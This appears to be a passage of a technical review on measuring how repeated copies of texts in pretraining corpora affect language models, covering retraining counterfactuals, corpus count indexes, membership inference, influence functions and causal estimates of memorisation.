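| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo 3 stopped improving once it could predict almost every token in its training examples. The smaller Qwen3 model reached its best score, 29.1%, after 8 epochs and then got worse.

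Much of the gain probably came from learning to finish answers before reaching the length limit, since an unfinished answer counts as wrong. The models finished about 24% of their answers after one epoch and about 89% after 32. The content of the examples seems to have mattered less. In a separate test, Olmo 3 learned about as well from solutions that ended in a wrong answer as from correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model already has, but the cause hasn't been established.

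Olmo 3 lost less accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after repeated training on 200 examples than after the same number of updates on new examples.

Most of the pretraining studies, however, measured loss, and by that measure this training would have looked harmful. Loss on new examples of the same kind rose substantially with more epochs, while scores on the problems themselves improved. Hernandez and colleagues likewise caution that the damage they measured in loss might not carry over to practical tasks, which they did not test.

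## Can the influence of repetition be measured in a trained model?

To find out how repetition changed an answer, we would have to compare two models. One trains on the corpus as it is, with k copies of a text, and the other trains on the same corpus with a single copy. For an answer a to a question q, the influence of the repetition is

log P(a | q; k copies) − log P(a | q; 1 copy)

The second model is a counterfactual, showing what would have happened under different conditions. In the dam example, it is trained on the agency story once instead of 90 times, and a is the earthquake. The experimenter also has to decide what replaces the other 89 copies, and should average the results over several training runs, because models differ by chance alone.

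Most researchers study how a model would change without one particular document, rather than how repetition affects it. Removing one copy of a repeated text usually changes the model very little because the other copies remain. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that removing one example takes away only the information that no other example contains. Each of the 90 reprints can therefore seem unimportant even if together they determine the answer.

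Retraining usually takes too much computation to be practical. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 was due to train on 5.93 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, that takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly 17,000 times as many as the largest run in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. Testing news stories separately would mean repeating the whole run for each one.

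### Rerunning a short stretch of training

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed by rerunning only 150 to 500 steps of OLMo 2's pretraining. They started from a saved checkpoint, replaced some of the documents that came next, and compared the result with a rerun on the original data. They chose facts the model had first learned during those steps, such as the capital of a country.

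When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, the models learned fewer of these facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, which was 17% to 44% of the data. Earlier training or indirect evidence may explain why the first replacement did not stop learning.

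*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that a model still got many facts right in Persian after researchers removed the Persian sentences that named both the subject and the object of each fact. The model might have carried the facts over from English, or the remaining Persian text might have contained enough clues. Removing the obvious copies of a claim may therefore leave much of its support in the training data.

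Nadkarni and colleagues also found that identical runs, with the same starting point and data order, gave different results. They attribute this to the way training spreads calculations across many processors, and they repeated each of these runs five times. Their method could also test repetition by cutting a text to one copy instead of removing it. But it measures the effect a few hundred steps later, and much of that effect may fade before training ends.

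### Counting copies in public corpora

Anyone can count the copies of a text in a public corpus. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built *Infini-gram*, a search engine that counts token sequences of any length. It uses suffix arrays, which Lee and colleagues used for deduplication. A suffix array lists a text's suffixes in sorted order, so all the suffixes that begin with a given sequence form a single block. In the array for "banana", the block for "an" holds "ana" and "anana", so "an" occurs twice.

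The program finds the first and last suffix in such a block by repeatedly halving the list, and the distance between them gives the count. With 500 billion entries, each search takes about 39 halvings. The index for RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, is about 10 terabytes, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The engine also covers Dolma, The Pile and C4.

If the model trained on the whole corpus, the number of exact matches for a passage is the minimum number of copies in its training data. The search misses reprints with different punctuation or line breaks because their token sequences differ. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, found that searches for a 140-word paragraph from a novel typically return no matches, even though the corpus contains many copies of the book. Sentences of 10 to 16 words are more likely to match.

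String searches for facts can miss relevant text and also count irrelevant text. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the football team "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds pages about the city. *LMEnt* reports that as string searches returned more results, the share of correct ones fell to as low as 27%, while it stayed above 97% for searches that used the paper's links between mentions and entities.

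Later training stages can add copies that the index doesn't cover. OLMo 2 finishes pretraining on a separate mixture of text that Nik Khah's counts leave out. Copies in this mixture could have more effect than the same number of earlier copies, because little training follows to weaken their effect, as with the late copies in *Hubble*.

### What verified counts reveal about loss

Nik Khah used these counts to study membership inference, the attempt to tell from a model's loss whether it was trained on a given text. The sentences came from the middle of six novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*. None of the comparison sentences occurred in the corpus, and most were sentences from the novels with one word changed, such as "house" to "cottage". The table shows how often OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter version had a lower loss on a real sentence than on a comparison sentence. Chance would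 give 50%.

| Sentences | Copies in the pretraining corpus | Real sentence had the lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of a novel | 1–9 | 66% |
| Middle of a novel | 10–99 | 59% |
| Middle of a novel | 100–999 | 57% |
| Famous lines | 1,192 (median) | 83% |

Between 1 and 999 copies, the differences are within the margin of error. The test worked well only on famous lines. There were twelve of those, so the true figure could be from 65% to 98%.

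A model of the same size in *Hubble* did better even with fewer copies, reaching 73% for book passages with 64 copies. But the inserted texts averaged about 100 tokens, so the test had more text to use than a short sentence provides, and the corpus was about an eighth the size of OLMo 2's.

Famous lines have more copies than ordinary sentences, but people also discuss, adapt and imitate them, which could make them easier to predict. To separate the effect of copies from these other differences, Nik Khah tested the same 747 ordinary sentences on OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose corpora contain different numbers of copies. One sentence from *Moby Dick* had about 100 copies in OLMo 2's corpus and 10 in Pythia's, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories had 5 and 14. If copies lower the loss, OLMo 2 should do relatively better on the *Moby Dick* sentence.

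The measured effect was very weak. Among sentences from the same book, the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Copies therefore explained less than 1% of the variation. With about 13 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.07 and not statistically significant. The real effect may be larger, because missed copies make the counts less accurate, which weakens any correlation.

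This method doesn't work for famous lines, because they are common in both corpora. The ratio between the two counts varied about 27-fold for ordinary sentences but only sixfold for famous lines. We therefore can't separate the effect of copies from the effect of fame where copies seem to have a strong effect. Larger models preferred the original famous lines over the edited versions more strongly than smaller models did, even though the lines were equally famous for every model, which is one sign that memory plays a part.

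A low loss can also reflect good writing. In over 90% of pairs, the models gave an original sentence a lower loss than its edited version, and for most model sizes the gap was about as large for sentences with one copy as for those with a hundred. The author's word usually fits better than the substitute, so a researcher who compared originals only with edited versions could mistake the lower loss for evidence of memorization.

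The success rate also depends on the comparison sentences. When Nik Khah used the same model and famous lines but compared them with newly written modern prose instead of edited versions, the rate rose from 83% to 94%.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

Influence functions estimate a document's effect without retraining. They compare the gradient for the document with the gradient for the answer. If the two point in similar directions, training on the document also makes the answer more likely. For a document z and an answer q, the estimate is

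I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives less weight to changes that would greatly raise the loss on other texts. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out is rarely true.

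Researchers usually estimate the effect of a group of documents by adding up the estimates for the individual documents. Heo, Yun and colleagues explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) that this fails for near-duplicates because their effects overlap.

The dam example shows how large the error can be. With k reprints and ten other articles, the loss is lowest when the log odds of the earthquake claim are log(k/10). At k = 90, this is 2.20, and the estimated influence of each reprint is the slope of that curve, 1/90. The sum for 89 reprints is 0.99, so the estimate predicts that removing them would lower the log odds to 1.21, a probability of 0.77. The correct probability is 1/11, or 0.09. The sum is too small because the influence of each remaining reprint grows as others are removed.

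Heo and colleagues add a correction for each pair of documents. The corrected estimates matched actual retraining more closely in six tests, but the tests used simple classifiers and small neural networks, not language models in pretraining.

Repetition also weakens the gradients that influence functions rely on, because the gradient for a token approaches zero as the model's predicted probability for that token approaches 1. Copies from which the model learned a text thoroughly can therefore appear to have little influence on the finished model.

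Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how well data attribution methods trace repeated facts. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, using 1 to 50 differently worded documents for each. For a fact with N documents, they measured what share of those documents appeared among the N that each method ranked highest. In one set of tests, TRAK found about 90% when each fact had one document, but under 10% when it had 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%.

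Yu and colleagues fixed much of the failure with two changes. They replaced the usual loss, −log p, with −log[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient doesn't vanish as p approaches 1, and they scored each document by its ten most influential tokens instead of all of them. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the two changes together raised the share of those documents found by a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%. This shows that the method can find the right documents, but it doesn't show that the method can predict how much the answer would change with fewer of them.

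### Influence estimates at pretraining scale

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues applied a method called TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training corpus, C4. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes even after heavy compression.

For about half of the facts tested, at least one of the ten passages TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding such passages. But training the model for one more step on a single passage raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points when TrackStar selected the passage, compared with 0.83 when the keyword search did. The passages that most affect an answer therefore don't always state the fact. Some only mention the answer often, or make that kind of answer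 more likely.

The top passages stated a fact less often when its subject and object appeared together in at least 10,000 passages than when they appeared together in 100 to 1,000. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that the model may learn very common facts early, so their gradients are small by the end of training. Some of the common "facts" were also meaningless. One question, for example, asked which country "City" is in.

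More recently, in *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) calculated influence estimates for a 70-billion-parameter model, but only over 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the text and once without the sentences relevant to particular facts. They could then check the estimates on facts that a model learned only when those sentences were included.

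The methods recovered these facts poorly. In the model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both the subject and the object. Sindlinger and colleagues leave open whether the number of relevant examples affects how well the methods work.

### Using the random order of training

Training software shuffles the corpus, so chance decides when a model sees each text. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses this random order to estimate how training on a text affects a model, without training another model. The paper defines memorization as the difference between a model's performance on a text it trained on and how it would have performed had it not trained on that text.

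Their method, called difference-in-differences, comes from economics:

effect = (change on trained texts) − (change on held-out texts)

Suppose the average log probability per token rises from −2.50 to −2.40 on a batch of texts that the model has just trained on, and from −2.52 to −2.45 over the same period on texts left out of training. The model would probably have improved by 0.07 on the batch anyway, so the estimated effect of training on it is 0.03. Some texts are easier to predict than others, but measuring the change in each text's score removes that difference. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model hadn't trained on the batch.

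Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using about 14,000 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts. Larger models memorized texts more strongly and for longer, while the smallest showed no detectable lasting memorization. By the end of the first epoch, the effect of many batches was no longer detectable, and the most recent batches had the strongest remaining effects. Pythia's developers had found that the order of training texts did not affect memorization. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in how the two groups measured and analysed memorization.

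These estimates are for one exposure to a text, averaged over a batch, and the corpus was deduplicated. The same method can't measure the effect of the number of copies, because shuffling randomizes when a text appears but not how often. Popular passages have more copies than obscure ones and may also be easier to learn. *Hubble* avoids this problem by assigning the number of copies at random, so easy texts are no more likely than hard ones to have many copies.

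A developer could do something similar with natural duplicates during a planned training run. For each of several thousand groups of duplicates, the developer would choose at random whether to keep every copy or just one. The difference between the two halves would measure the average effect of repetition, but not its effect on any single claim.

### Why confidence doesn't reveal the count

If a model gives the earthquake claim a probability of 0.9, we can't infer that the training data contained 90 reprints. A predictor that uses only frequency would give the same probability for 9 texts against 1 as for 9,000 against 1,000. The number of copies also becomes harder to recover as the probability approaches 1, because further copies barely change the probability.

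Many things besides repetition can make a model equally confident in a claim. The claim may have appeared late in training, or in a kind of source that the model learned to give more weight. It may be easy to guess from related facts, or its wording may sound natural. Later training to turn the model into a chat assistant can also change its answers. We would need to know the size of all these effects before we could use the model's probability for the claim to estimate how often it appeared in the training data.

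### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't count copies in unpublished training corpora, including those of the leading commercial models. Counts from a public corpus are a poor substitute. For Nik Khah's 747 ordinary sentences, the rank correlation between counts in OLMo 2's and Pythia's corpora was only 0.15, so a sentence that is common in one may be rare in the other.

Some developers disclosed a lot about duplication in 2025 and 2026. The Olmo 3 team published its training data and its figures for deduplication and repetition. The reports on K2-V2, FineWeb2 and Fine PT-PT Web explain how the weight given to a text depends on its number of duplicates.

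Describing a corpus as "deduplicated" does not show how many duplicates remain. *Hubble* did not deduplicate its web text further because the text's publishers had already done so. Yet Fang and colleagues found many remaining duplicates in DCLM-baseline, the source of that text. A useful disclosure would give the number of copies left after all processing, how often the model saw each source, and the same figures for later training stages. A developer that keeps its corpus private could also run a search index over it and publish counts for texts that outsiders ask about.
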